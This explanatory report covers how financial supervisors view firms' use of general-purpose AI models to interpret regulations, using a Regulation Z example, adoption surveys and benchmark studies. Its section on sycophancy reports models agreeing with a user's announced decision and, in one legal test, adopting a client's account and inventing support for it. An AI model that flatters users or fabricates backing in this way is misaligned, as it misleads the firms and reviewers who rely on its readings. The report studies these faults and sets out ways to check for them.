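# How financial supervisors treat regulated firms' use of AI to interpret rules

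## Rules, interpretations and the AI tools firms use to read them

Banks, brokers, insurers and investment advisers are subject to large bodies of rules, and each firm has to decide what those rules require of its own business. Firms have traditionally given that job to lawyers and compliance officers. Many now also put such questions to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, which are trained for many tasks rather than for compliance alone. A firm that accepts a model's answer may then base policies and controls on it.

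Supervisors are the public or self-regulatory bodies that examine regulated firms and can require them to change what they do. In the United States they include the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for national banks, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for investment advisers, and FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Apart from the European Union, which has its AI Act, regulators have mostly relied on existing rulebooks for AI, according to A-Team Insight's *What the Regulator Wants to See*, an article in the financial technology trade press. The people who drafted those rulebooks had human advisers and statistical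 software in mind, and it is often unclear how the requirements on testing, records and personal responsibility apply to a chatbot's reading of a regulation.

### From rule text to control

A rule affects a firm's customers through several steps. A legislature or agency writes the text for every firm of a certain kind. Each firm then forms a regulatory interpretation, its settled view of what the rule requires in its own circumstances. The firm turns that interpretation into a policy for staff and systems to follow. It also sets controls to enforce the policy, such as a screen that blocks a loan until a disclosure is on file, or a monthly check of sample files. An AI-derived interpretation is one whose substance comes from the output of a general-purpose model, whether or not a person reviewed it.

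Firms seldom read the text of a rule alone, because supervisors also publish their views of good practice. This supervisory guidance does not bind firms as a law or rule does, but firms plan around it. FINRA now publishes its annual oversight report earlier in the year because members said they found it useful for compliance planning. FINRA (2025) listed the uses of generative AI it had seen among brokers, but stated that the list created no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones.

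The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that writes the main federal rules on consumer credit, prints official interpretations beneath the text of its regulations. In one, on the definitions page for its lending disclosure rule, the CFPB explains that home builders and merchants must follow the rule's advertising provisions even if they do not meet its definition of a creditor. A builder who read only the definition could wrongly conclude that the rule did not apply to builders.

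Supervisors check all this mainly through examinations, in which staff request documents, interview people and test samples of transactions. Advisers who answered the Investment Adviser Association's *Survey* (2026) reported that recent SEC examinations most often covered advertising and marketing (57%), books and records (53%) and conflicts of interest (53%). Many examinations end with a list of things for the firm to fix. A suspected breach can lead to an enforcement action, a formal proceeding that can end in a penalty, an order to repay customers or a ban on individuals.

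### A lender with a $5 fee

Suppose a US lender offers $200 loans, which borrowers repay in four instalments, and charges a compulsory $5 loan fee on each loan. Before the launch, someone at the firm asks a general-purpose model whether Regulation Z applies. Regulation Z is the CFPB rule that implements the Truth in Lending Act, the federal law that requires lenders to tell consumers what credit costs. The model's answer is no, because the loans have no more than four instalments. The firm accepts the answer and makes 20,000 loans.

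The answer is wrong. Regulation Z generally covers a lender when four conditions are all met. The lender must offer credit to consumers, and must do so regularly, which for ordinary unsecured loans means more than 25 times a year. The credit must be mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It must also either carry a finance charge or be payable in more than four instalments under a written agreement. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) joins these last two alternatives with the word "or", and its definition of a creditor contains the same pair. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, still carried the coverage wording unchanged in May 2025.

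Either condition is enough. The model checked only the number of instalments, which was four. Its conclusion would follow only if the loans also carried no finance charge.

This lender's $200 loans do carry a finance charge. The CFPB's *§ 1026.4 Finance charge* includes any charge that the consumer pays and the creditor imposes as an incident to, or a condition of, extending credit. It excludes charges of a type that a customer would also pay in a comparable cash transaction. The $5 fee counts because the lender requires it from everyone who borrows the $200, and borrowing money has no cash equivalent in which the same fee would arise. The regulation also lists loan fees as an example of a finance charge, so a charge does not have to be interest to qualify.

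People make this mistake too, or at least come close to it. On BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, one user described a down-payment assistance loan with no interest, a single repayment and an origination fee, and asked whether the fee alone would satisfy the finance charge condition or whether the borrower had to pay interest. Unlike this user, the lender in the example already has an answer, which gives it no reason to ask such a question.

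The consequences run down the chain as follows.

| Link | With the correct reading | With the model's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rule text | Finance charge, or more than four instalments | The same text |
| Interpretation | Regulation Z applies because of the $5 fee | Regulation Z does not apply |
| Policy | Give each borrower the required disclosures before the loan | Give no Regulation Z disclosures |
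| Control | Block any loan that lacks a disclosure; sample the files | Check that no loan has a fifth instalment |
| 20,000 loans later | A few missed disclosures, most of which the control finds | No disclosures at all, and clean test results |

Mistakes made later in the process are usually smaller and easier to find than a wrong interpretation. If a clerk forgets a disclosure, one borrower doesn't receive it, and the monthly sample may well catch the mistake, because it compares what staff did with what the policy requires. That comparison can't expose a wrong interpretation, because the policy itself is wrong, and the more closely staff follow it, the more complete the breach becomes. In the example, the lender has advanced $4 million and collected $100,000 in fees before anyone has reason to reread the regulation, and every internal report in that time has been favourable.

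The error also spreads to the contract template, the staff training and the software that issues the loans. When the firm plans a $300 loan with a $6 fee, someone will probably look up the earlier decision and reuse it. The lender still has the duty to disclose, whatever tool it consulted.

Even the correct reading would have left more to interpret. The Truth in Lending Act excuses a lender from stating an annual percentage rate where the amount financed is more than $75 and the finance charge is no more than $7.50. So this lender would have to disclose the $5 charge and other terms of the loan, but not the rate. A firm that relies on a model for the first interpretation is likely to rely on it for the next.

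### Wrong, contestable, and neither

The lender's reading is wrong because it leaves out words in the text that decide the case. Other readings are contestable, meaning that competent lawyers who have read every relevant word still disagree about them.

Regulation Z also raises questions that have more than one defensible answer. Some of its provisions apply to credit cards even if there is no finance charge and the credit is repayable in four or fewer instalments. In May 2024 the CFPB took the view that an online account through which a shopper draws interest-free, pay-in-four loans could be a "credit card", and it withdrew that view a year later. A firm that had decided either way in 2023 would have had a respectable argument, and a careful second reader could not have said that it had simply made a mistake.

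A firm should correct a wrong reading by going back to the text, but a contestable reading needs someone with authority to weigh how much risk the firm will accept, make a decision and record the reasons. A model's fluent, unqualified answer doesn't show which kind of reading it is. The $5 answer and a defensible answer about pay-in-four accounts could have much the same tone, and both could cite a section number.

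An interpretation also differs from the outputs that financial firms are used to testing. A calculation has one right result once the inputs and the formula are fixed. For example, 20,000 fees of $5 come to $100,000. A prediction can be checked against later events. If the lender's credit score puts a borrower's chance of default at 3%, the lender can wait a few months and compare its forecasts with the repayments. But repayment data can't show whether Regulation Z applies. Only a court or an agency can settle that with authority, and neither ever rules on most of the questions a firm faces. A firm may go years without a complaint or an objection from examiners, but that doesn't show whether its reading is correct.

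Firms therefore have to check interpretations by arguing from the text of the rule and any official reading of it. Checking this way is slow and hard to automate, which helps explain the appeal of a tool that produces the argument as well as the conclusion.

### How a model arrives at a reading

A general-purpose model generates text one piece at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before, based on patterns in a very large body of training text. If a user asks about Regulation Z without supplying any documents, the answer draws on that training text, which may include the regulation itself, older versions of it, law firm newsletters and mistaken posts about it.

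Many firms add retrieval from a document store. Software splits the rules, guidance and internal policies into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software searches the index for the passages that seem closest to it and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer, often citing the passages.

Retrieval helps, but each step can still fail. A store that holds a 2012 edition of a regulation will return the 2012 wording until someone replaces that edition. The search may also find one necessary passage and miss another. In the running example, the coverage test and the definition of "finance charge" are in different sections. If the search returned only the coverage test, the model would have to rely on its training text for the meaning of "finance charge", and there the phrase often means interest. Even when the search returns every necessary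 passage, the model can misapply them.

False AI output is usually called hallucination. FINRA's *GenAI*, the section of its 2026 oversight report on generative AI, uses the term for output that is "inaccurate or misleading, yet is presented as factual information". In a single line of the long report, FINRA gives "incorrect interpretation of rules, regulations or policies" as one example and warns that it can affect a firm's decisions.

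FINRA's definition covers two kinds of error, and one is much harder for a reviewer to catch. A model may invent a source, such as a section, case or guidance letter, which anyone who looks up the reference will discover. Or it may misread a real source, in which case looking it up can falsely reassure the reviewer. In the $5 example, the reviewer opens the regulation, sees that it contains the phrase "more than four installments", and may go no further. To catch the error, the reviewer has to read the entire sentence and then the definition of a finance charge. Retrieval makes invented sources less likely because it gives the model real passages to cite. It does much less to prevent misreading, and may make a misreading more persuasive by putting a genuine reference next to it.

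How often either fault occurs depends on the tool and the question. For supervision, it is more useful to know how widely human review varies. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, but that review can be anything from a glance at the citation to a fresh reading of the rule.

### Three stages of regtech

Firms were using software to meet regulatory obligations long before general-purpose AI models existed. The industry calls this technology regtech, and it has passed through roughly three stages. Each stage has moved the point at which somebody decides what a rule means.

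The earliest products were databases and alerts. A supplier collected rules from many agencies, sorted them by subject and sent a notice, sometimes with a short summary, when one changed. The supplier did not know the client's products and did not claim to advise on them. A lawyer or compliance officer at the firm read the new text, decided what it required and normally recorded that interpretation in a memorandum.

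Supervisors and trade bodies next tried to put rules into a form that computers could process. The most modest attempt was FINRA's machine-readable rulebook, introduced in 2022. FINRA tagged rules with terms from a common vocabulary so that software could find the ones that concern, say, a certain type of product. The tags help a firm find a rule, but the firm still has to interpret it.

In 2018 and 2019, the FCA and the Bank of England worked with a group of banks on the UK's digital regulatory reporting pilots, which tested whether a reporting requirement could be written as code that draws the right figures from a bank's own systems. Legal drafting can leave a term slightly open, but code has to either include a given loan or exclude it, so the people writing the code had to settle ambiguities that each bank had previously resolved for itself. Because the regulators took part, they could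 do this openly.

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body for the derivatives market, has put this approach into regular use. In its Digital Regulatory Reporting project, member firms agree on a common reading of trade reporting rules, and ISDA publishes it as code that firms can run or compare with their own systems. The first version covered revised US swap reporting rules that took effect in December 2022. A firm that uses the code therefore accepts that reading. If the reading is wrong, many firms could be wrong together, but specialists debated it before any firm relied on it, and anyone with access to the code can inspect what they decided.

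General-purpose models reverse much of that. The model produces an interpretation when an employee types a question, so nobody has settled it in advance. The interpretation concerns one firm's facts and may change with the wording of the question or with a new version of the model. The model's developer has not considered how Regulation Z applies to $200 loans and does not know that anyone has asked. If a compliance officer pastes the output into a policy without studying the rule, the firm has an interpretation that no person formed. If the officer studies the rule and agrees with the output, the officer has settled the interpretation, as officers did when they used databases and alerts.

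Using AI to interpret rules is a large change in who does the interpreting. It happened without the committees and pilot projects that came before shared reporting code, because an employee needs only a chat window to ask an AI tool what a rule means.

### How many firms do this

There are many published figures on AI in finance, but few cover its use for interpreting rules separately. Most show how many firms use AI for any purpose, or how AI systems are distributed across departments and technical functions. Readers can only guess from these figures what share of firms rely on AI-derived interpretations.

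FINRA's list of 14 types of AI use includes coding, translation, sentiment analysis and drafting content, but not interpreting rules. The most common type among its members is "Summarization and Information Extraction", according to a FINRA report that Covington, a law firm, dates to 9 December 2025. This category would cover a request to summarize a new rule, but also a request to summarize an analyst's report on a mining company. Asking whether a rule applies might instead fall under "Conversational AI & Question Answering". FINRA drew on a survey of firms and on contacts with other regulators, but its list does not give the number of firms for any type of use.

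The UK has better data, from the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October 2026 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Participation was voluntary and open until 31 July, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Of the respondents, 86% were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators cautioned that the surveys differ in sample and scope. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems firms reported.

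The breakdown by business area is more informative about rule reading. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that operations and IT accounted for about 31% of systems and no other area for more than 11%, so legal and compliance departments can each have had at most about a tenth. These shares may understate how much those departments use AI, because the survey counts systems. A bank that gives all its staff one general-purpose assistant may well report a single system under operations and IT, even if its compliance team consults the assistant every day. The total also depends heavily on a few large users, since ten firms accounted for 43% of all systems.

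Much the same is true of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps for a user. DIGIT reported that 80% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, most often to support human decisions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The most common types were coding agents and general office productivity agents. Rule reading is likely to go unrecorded when it is done with office productivity agents.

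The previous UK survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered 118 firms. Foundation models, the large general models on which tools like chatbots run, made up 17% of all uses of AI. In legal departments the share was 29%, the highest of any business area. Legal departments may have had few AI tools in all, so the percentage does not show heavy use, but it suggests that when lawyers in finance took up AI, they tended to choose models that read and write text. A further 32% of firms expected to start using AI for regulatory compliance and reporting within three years, though this category covers both filling in returns and working out what a rule means.

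International figures have the same gap. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 69% of financial firms had reached at least the pilot stage with AI for data and knowledge management, a category that could easily include a searchable store of rules and policies. Fraud detection (58%) and credit risk modelling (54%) were the most common risk and compliance uses. Both involve prediction, which supervisors have known how to examine for years.

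The survey of US investment advisers comes closest to the people who read the rules, because compliance staff answered it. The Investment Adviser Association and two consultancies, ACA Group and Yuter Compliance Consulting, surveyed 411 firms from late April through May 2026 and found that 80% had formally adopted AI tools. A-Team Insight reported that the 2025 figure, which covered AI for internal work, was about 40% of 577 firms. Adoption seems to have doubled in a year, even allowing for a different set of respondents and perhaps a different question. The organisers recruited from their own members, clients and contacts, so firms that pay for compliance help may be over-represented.

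These firms were also not asked whether they used the tools to read rules, but some probably did, because their compliance staff had many rules to read and few colleagues to ask. In 45% of the firms the compliance programme had two to five staff, and about 60% of chief compliance officers also held another job, such as finance chief or general counsel. Formal checks on the output were less common than the tools. A policy or procedure for human-in-the-loop oversight existed at 48% of firms, and 37% had one for testing and validating the output. If all these percentages share the same base, at least 32% of the firms had adopted AI without any formal requirement that a person review its output.

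## How accurate and consistent AI readings of rules are

Before a firm can test an AI tool's readings of rules, it has to decide what a good answer is. Four properties matter, and a tool can have one without the others. Its citations should lead to real provisions that support the answer. It should interpret those provisions correctly. It should give the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. If it states how confident it is, that confidence should match how often it is right, which statisticians call calibration.

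In the running example, the lender received a wrong answer from a model, which was that Regulation Z did not apply. The model could have cited the right section, given the same answer a hundred times and reported 95% confidence, so a check on citations or consistency would not have caught the error. Tools also sometimes reach the right conclusion but cite a source that does not exist. A supplier's single accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a firm until it knows which property the supplier measured.

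### Citations

The European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority, both EU agencies, publish official answers to firms' questions about the rules, and these can be used to test AI models. Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, collected 2,138 of the questions, gave a small model, Llama 3.2, extra training in four ways, and tested the resulting models on 100 questions that were not in the training data. Three other AI models graded each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, relevance and citations. A separate program compared the citations with those in the official answer. It gives a high score only if the model includes most of the official answer's citations and few others.

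The AI judges gave their highest grades to the version trained to imitate good answers, which had the lowest citation score. Its answers were longer and had three times as many citations, which the judges took as evidence even though most were unsupported. Versions trained on pairs of better and worse answers wrote more concisely and cited more accurately. Larger models probably cite better than Llama 3.2 does, but the judges' failure should worry any firm that plans to have one model check another.

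Giving a model the rulebook helps less than one might expect. Rakhmasari and colleagues cite earlier work by Onweller and colleagues, who found that only 39% to 77% of leading models' cited claims were correct and that adding retrieval did not close the gap.

Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested retrieval and answering separately using ObliQA, a set of questions on the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own regulator. According to *RIRAG* (2024), the paper that introduced ObliQA, a model wrote the questions from passages containing obligations, with instructions to imagine what a compliance officer would ask the regulator. Every question therefore has an answer in the rules, which makes the test easier than a compliance officer's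 job, where nobody knows at the start whether any rule applies.

Even so, the search often failed. An untuned search model put the correct passage among its first ten results for about one question in four. Three stages of tuning raised this to about three in four, somewhat better than the 68% achieved by a plain keyword search. For the remaining quarter, the model writing the answer did not receive the relevant provision.

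Deußer and colleagues then took the rulebook away altogether. They asked two compact models, of a size that a bank can run on its own hardware, to answer from memory, and scored the answers with a standard measure for this kind of test. The measure adds the share of the answer that the passages support to the share of the passages' obligations that the answer covers, subtracts a penalty for contradictions, and rescales the total to run from 0 to 1. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the sums were as follows:

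- with the passages, (0.894 + 0.301 − 0.189 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.67
- from memory, (0.883 + 0.169 − 0.081 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.66

The scores are almost equal, but the researchers found that the answers written from memory were plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing. Vagueness kept their scores up, because a sentence that commits to no particular provision seldom contradicts one. The second term, coverage of obligations, is a better guide. It fell by almost half without the passages, and was poor even with them, at 30%. A compliance team needs to know about every obligation, so it should ask a supplier for the coverage figure before any overall score.

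### Correct readings

Some tests that appear to measure how well AI interprets rules mostly measure how well it looks up information. *A Report on Financial Regulations Challenge at COLING 2025* (2024) describes a competition that included the EU's rules on derivatives and their reporting. Its basic tasks included expanding abbreviations, recognising definitions and finding the web link to a regulation. A model could do these tasks well and still fail to determine whether a firm must report a particular trade.

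*Large Language Model in Financial Regulatory Interpretation* (Cao and Feinstein, 2024) reports an early test on bank capital rules, in which four models applied the Basel Committee's market risk standard to 40 simulated holdings. GPT-4 found the right risk weight every time but sorted only 85% of the holdings into the right category, or "bucket". Claude 3 Opus had almost the same results, while the older GPT-3.5 got 10% of the buckets right. The two best models were therefore weakest at the step closest to interpretation, deciding what kind of holding the bank has. GPT-4 also did better when the researchers uploaded the pages as images rather than as PDF files, so changing how a firm loads its documents may also change its error rate.

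Those models are now several generations old, and their scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform, but the same kinds of question may still cause trouble. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) describes a system that compares new rules with a firm's policies and flags gaps. Of the 47 gaps it missed in live use, 23 involved chains of amendments to the Basel III standards. In one such chain, on the liquid assets a bank must hold, the reader has to follow a revised Basel text back to an earlier one and then across to an article of EU law, because none of the three documents gives the meaning on its own.

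In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) built 1,127 multiple-choice questions to test whether AI models can identify how one EU legal act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its scope. Each model answered from memory, then with the two relevant acts provided, and then with misleading versions of those acts in which the researchers had changed a date, an exception or the relation between two provisions. With four options per question, guessing would score 25%.

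| Model | From memory | With the correct documents | With altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

The middle column is encouraging for firms, because a 2025 model with the right documents made only about one mistake in 40 on questions that depend on the links between legal acts. The last column is harder to interpret. A lawyer given a doctored regulation would often go wrong too, and the researchers designed the changes to mislead. But the prompt allowed the models to disregard suspect documents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered many of the questions correctly without any documents. Accuracy also fell most for the two strongest models. The quality of a firm's document store may therefore matter as much as its choice of model,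 because even a capable model will apply an outdated rule if the store supplies one.

### Repeated and reworded questions

A general-purpose model can give different answers to exactly the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured how often this happens. They took 500 US federal appeals cases in which a judge had dissented, and had a model summarise the facts and the best arguments on each side and change the names. They asked three leading models of late 2024 which party should win, 20 times per question, with every available setting fixed to remove randomness. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same.

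Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it was given. The definition of unstable is strict, and for GPT-4o and Gemini many of the unstable questions had only one or two answers that differed from the rest. Still, a user who asks once can't know whether the answer is one of those.

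In the same experiment, Claude 3.5 was by far the most consistent of the three main models, but it agreed with the court only 53% of the time, slightly above chance. Scores near 50% were to be expected because these were hard cases on which judges had split. The questions were contestable, in the report's terms. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed because the model gave the arguments different weight on each run.

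If a firm runs a question 20 times and gets both answers, the question probably needs a person with authority to decide it. If all 20 runs agree, the firm learns much less, because a model that overlooks the words "finance charge" may overlook them every time.

Rewording a question affects the consistency of AI answers more than repeating it does. The issue became prominent in 2024, when Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) put the question to a small open model, which said that it could count. When they added the seemingly neutral words "If not, what would you call it?", the model said that it typically did not. The researchers present this as a demonstration on one small model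 and accept that larger ones may be harder to sway. They also report that Lee and Egbert put Newsom's question to ChatGPT 100 times and got a plain yes 68 times and a qualified answer the other 32.

In a larger experiment, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025, *Prompting from the bench*) asked 15 models about 138 insurance scenarios, wording each question nine ways, such as "is John covered", "is John not covered" and "do you disagree" that John is covered. A model gave the same substantive answer to all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because some of the wordings contain double negatives that confuse people too. Without the four most troublesome wordings, answers still agreed in only 33% of cases. GPT-4 was far more consistent than the other models, giving the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings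 in 125 of the 138 scenarios.

The researchers chose models with little training beyond the basic stages to test a claim by some judges and scholars that training on enough text teaches a model what words ordinarily mean. Today's commercial systems have had much more training and are probably more consistent, but a firm should check this before assuming it, by trying its own questions in several wordings, which takes minutes.

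Legal scholars draw different conclusions from such results. Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that language models are not yet fit for use in judging. Waldon and colleagues would use them only to challenge a judge's reasoning, which may turn up arguments the judge had overlooked. This use suits compliance departments well, because an argument is useful even if the model would give the opposite one when asked again.

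### Confidence

Stability is how much a model's answers vary over many runs, while confidence applies to a single answer. To measure calibration, testers group answers by stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share of answers in each group that are right. If 90 out of 100 answers given at 90% confidence are right, the model is well calibrated at that level. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers is called the expected calibration error.

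*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested AI readings of two broad UK standards: the FCA's requirement that promotions be "fair, clear and not misleading", and its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The test used 168 short scenarios about cryptoasset promotions. The main model, GPT-OSS 120B, gave the right verdict on 96% of the ordinary scenarios under the promotions standard and 74% under the Consumer Duty.

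The model's stated confidence was off by 22 to 27 percentage points on average. Sarkar then adjusted it with a simple formula fitted to 20 scenarios with known answers, which reduced the error to between 4 and 10 points. So a firm can largely correct a model's overconfidence if it has a set of questions with known answers, but many rules have no such set.

The experiment also revealed a weakness that the accuracy and calibration scores had not shown. Sarkar inserted reassuring statements, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", into promotions that broke the rules. The model's accuracy then fell from 74% to 27% under the Consumer Duty, but only from 96% to 92% under the first standard. A second model, from another developer, agreed with the first on the altered Consumer Duty promotions barely more often than chance. The sample is small, a model wrote the scenarios and one person set the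 labels, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The weakness still matters because compliance files are full of reassuring statements, usually written by the business unit that wants approval.

### Asking for the answer the firm wants

People in a firm who ask about a rule usually prefer one answer. A product manager with a launch date may ask, "We're exempt because there are only four instalments, right?" Models tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy, so a question worded this way may get the firm the permission it wants even if no one intends to cheat.

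*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) reported this weakness in the models of that time, which often gave seemingly genuine answers to legal questions that rested on false premises, and predicted their own errors poorly. Developers have since worked on the problem, and Parikh's *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) shows how much progress they have made. Parikh tested 106 models, some released as late as autumn 2026, on 20 personal choices such as what to call a cat or which job to take. Parikh presented each option in turn as the user's favourite, so that a model's own preference would cancel out.

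Older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?" to the end of a question. In five of six model families, the newest versions agree less. But when the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with a neutral question, one recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" and 48 points more often when the user announced a decision. The more tentative "maybe?" drew about 27 points more agreement than "right?".

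Experiments suggest that models often give in to a user's opinion even when a question has a right answer, as it does where a regulation settles the matter. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used exam questions that the models still answered correctly after the researchers swapped the options around, which showed that they knew the answers. The models abandoned some of those answers when a user gave a wrong opinion, and more of them when the user repeated it over several rounds. In *DLawBench* (2026), a test built on legal consultations over several turns, models adopted the client's account of the facts and the law, then used real legal knowledge to defend it, sometimes inventing support. A reviewer would find this much harder to spot than simple agreement, because the result looks like a legal opinion.

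Users can also get a permissive answer by asking repeatedly. Suppose that a neutrally worded question to a model returns "exempt" in 6 runs out of 20 and "not exempt" in 14. An employee who asks once has a 30% chance of getting "exempt". One who opens a new chat after each "not exempt" has an 83% chance of getting it within five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵), and 97% within ten. Purushothama and colleagues use the term "prompt shopping" for cases where users deliberately vary the wording until they get the answer they want. Employees who honestly believe that the product is exempt can do the same thing unintentionally, because they take each "not exempt" as a sign that the question was unclear and rephrase it.

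Wording questions neutrally would remove part of the problem. A firm can require staff to ask whether a rule applies without mentioning the answer they hope for or any decision already made. It can also ask the model for the strongest case on each side, in separate chats. If the two cases are equally strong, the model's first answer is weak evidence of whether the rule applies.

### From error rates to wrong policies

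Suppose a bank has a model interpret 1,200 obligations, and 3% of the readings are wrong. If reviewers catch 70% of those 36 errors, about 11 remain, and the bank may base a policy and a control on each one.

The assumed 3% error rate is not far-fetched. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 2.5% of the EU-law questions wrong when it was given the correct documents, equivalent to 30 errors in 1,200. Without them it got 29.5% wrong, equivalent to 354 errors. The questions were multiple choice with four options, whereas a bank has to interpret its obligations without a list of possible answers, and someone has to find the right documents first.

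The 70% catch rate is the less reliable number, because it depends on reviewers checking every reading against the rule. Some will approve a fluent answer after a glance at the citation. The table therefore uses the 70% rate for readings that reviewers check against the rule, and an assumed rate of zero for those they approve on appearance.

| Error rate | Wrong readings | Left if reviewers check every reading | Left if they approve half on appearance | Left if they approve four in five on appearance |
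|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 3% | 36 | 11 | 23 | 31 |
| 10% | 120 | 36 | 78 | 103 |

A tool with a 1% error rate and inattentive reviewers leaves about as many wrong readings as a tool with a 3% rate and careful reviewers. A low error rate is likely to make reviewers less attentive. At 1%, a reviewer sees one mistake in every 100 readings, and after the first few dozen correct ones it takes discipline to keep checking each reading against the regulation. A firm that buys a better model and then relaxes its review may end up with as many wrong readings as before.

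How often compliance staff defer in this way is uncertain, and the experiments above provide only indirect evidence. The judges in the EU test that rewarded answers for citations that did not support them were AI systems, not people. The case of the legal expert who found nothing unsound in contradictory answers is more relevant. If an expert can find either of two opposite conclusions sound, a reviewer who sees only one of them has little reason to object.

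If a model handles chains of amendments badly, its 36 mistakes will also tend to cluster in a few areas of law, the same ones reviewers find hardest. A catch rate measured on easy obligations will then overstate how many of these mistakes reviewers catch. Other firms that use the same model may make the same mistakes.

None of this proves that people would do better. Compliance officers also misread rules, and a fair comparison would give them the same 1,200 obligations under the same time pressure. The studies here offer only partial comparisons with people. Appeals judges with full briefing disagreed on all 500 cases that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used. In the insurance study, GPT-4 at its best matched the majority view of ordinary readers in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". But a majority of ordinary readers can be wrong about a regulation, so matching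 their view doesn't establish accuracy.

A firm can at least measure how often its own reviewers catch wrong readings. It could slip a few dozen readings that it knows to be wrong into the review queue, some with invented citations and some that misread real provisions, and count how many of each kind the reviewers correct. The count for misread provisions will be the more useful one.

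## Whether a rule-reading tool counts as a model under US bank guidance

An AI tool that reads rules does not count as a model under the US banking agencies' current guidance, and it probably did not under the previous guidance either. If it counted, a large bank would already have procedures for checking it and specialists to apply them. Banks have relied on statistical models for decades, and their supervisors have published views on how to test them. In model risk management, as this work is known, a bank tests and approves a model before staff use it, monitors it afterwards and limits how far anyone may rely on it.

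### Two definitions of a model

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, was the main text for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, all three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which the OCC sent to national banks as Bulletin 2026-13.

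The 2011 guidance defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs may be matters of judgement, "provided that the output is quantitative in nature". A model could therefore use a loan officer's opinion of a company's managers to estimate a number, such as the company's chance of default.

In 2026 the agencies narrowed the definition of a model, keeping "quantitative estimates" but requiring the method to be "complex". They left out simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. In a footnote they also excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to other kinds of AI, such as machine-learning systems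 that produce credit scores.

### The $5 answer under both definitions

Suppose the lender in the running example is a national bank with more than $30 billion in assets, the size for which the agencies expect the 2026 guidance to matter most. Its AI tool produces the answer that Regulation Z does not apply because the loans have no more than four instalments. This answer includes a number, but it is a conclusion about the meaning of a legal text rather than an estimate, so it falls outside the 2011 definition. It would also fall outside the 2026 definition, even without the footnote on generative AI.

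There is a reasonable argument that a rule-reading tool does count as a model. A general-purpose language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and those are quantitative estimates. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the longer Federal Reserve and OCC document behind SR 11-7, divides a model into three parts, which handle inputs, turn them into estimates, and translate the estimates into useful business information. On this view, the probabilities are the estimates, which the tool translates into a written answer.

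A language model's probabilities are for which words come next. The bank never sees them and could not compare them with how its loans perform. The agencies' examples of what models do, by contrast, include valuing positions and measuring risk. The narrower reading, which excludes language models, is better, but a bank that treated them as models before April 2026 had some basis for doing so.

The table applies both definitions to several tools that the bank might use for the same product.

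| Tool and output | 2011 definition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score: 3% chance of default | Model | Model |
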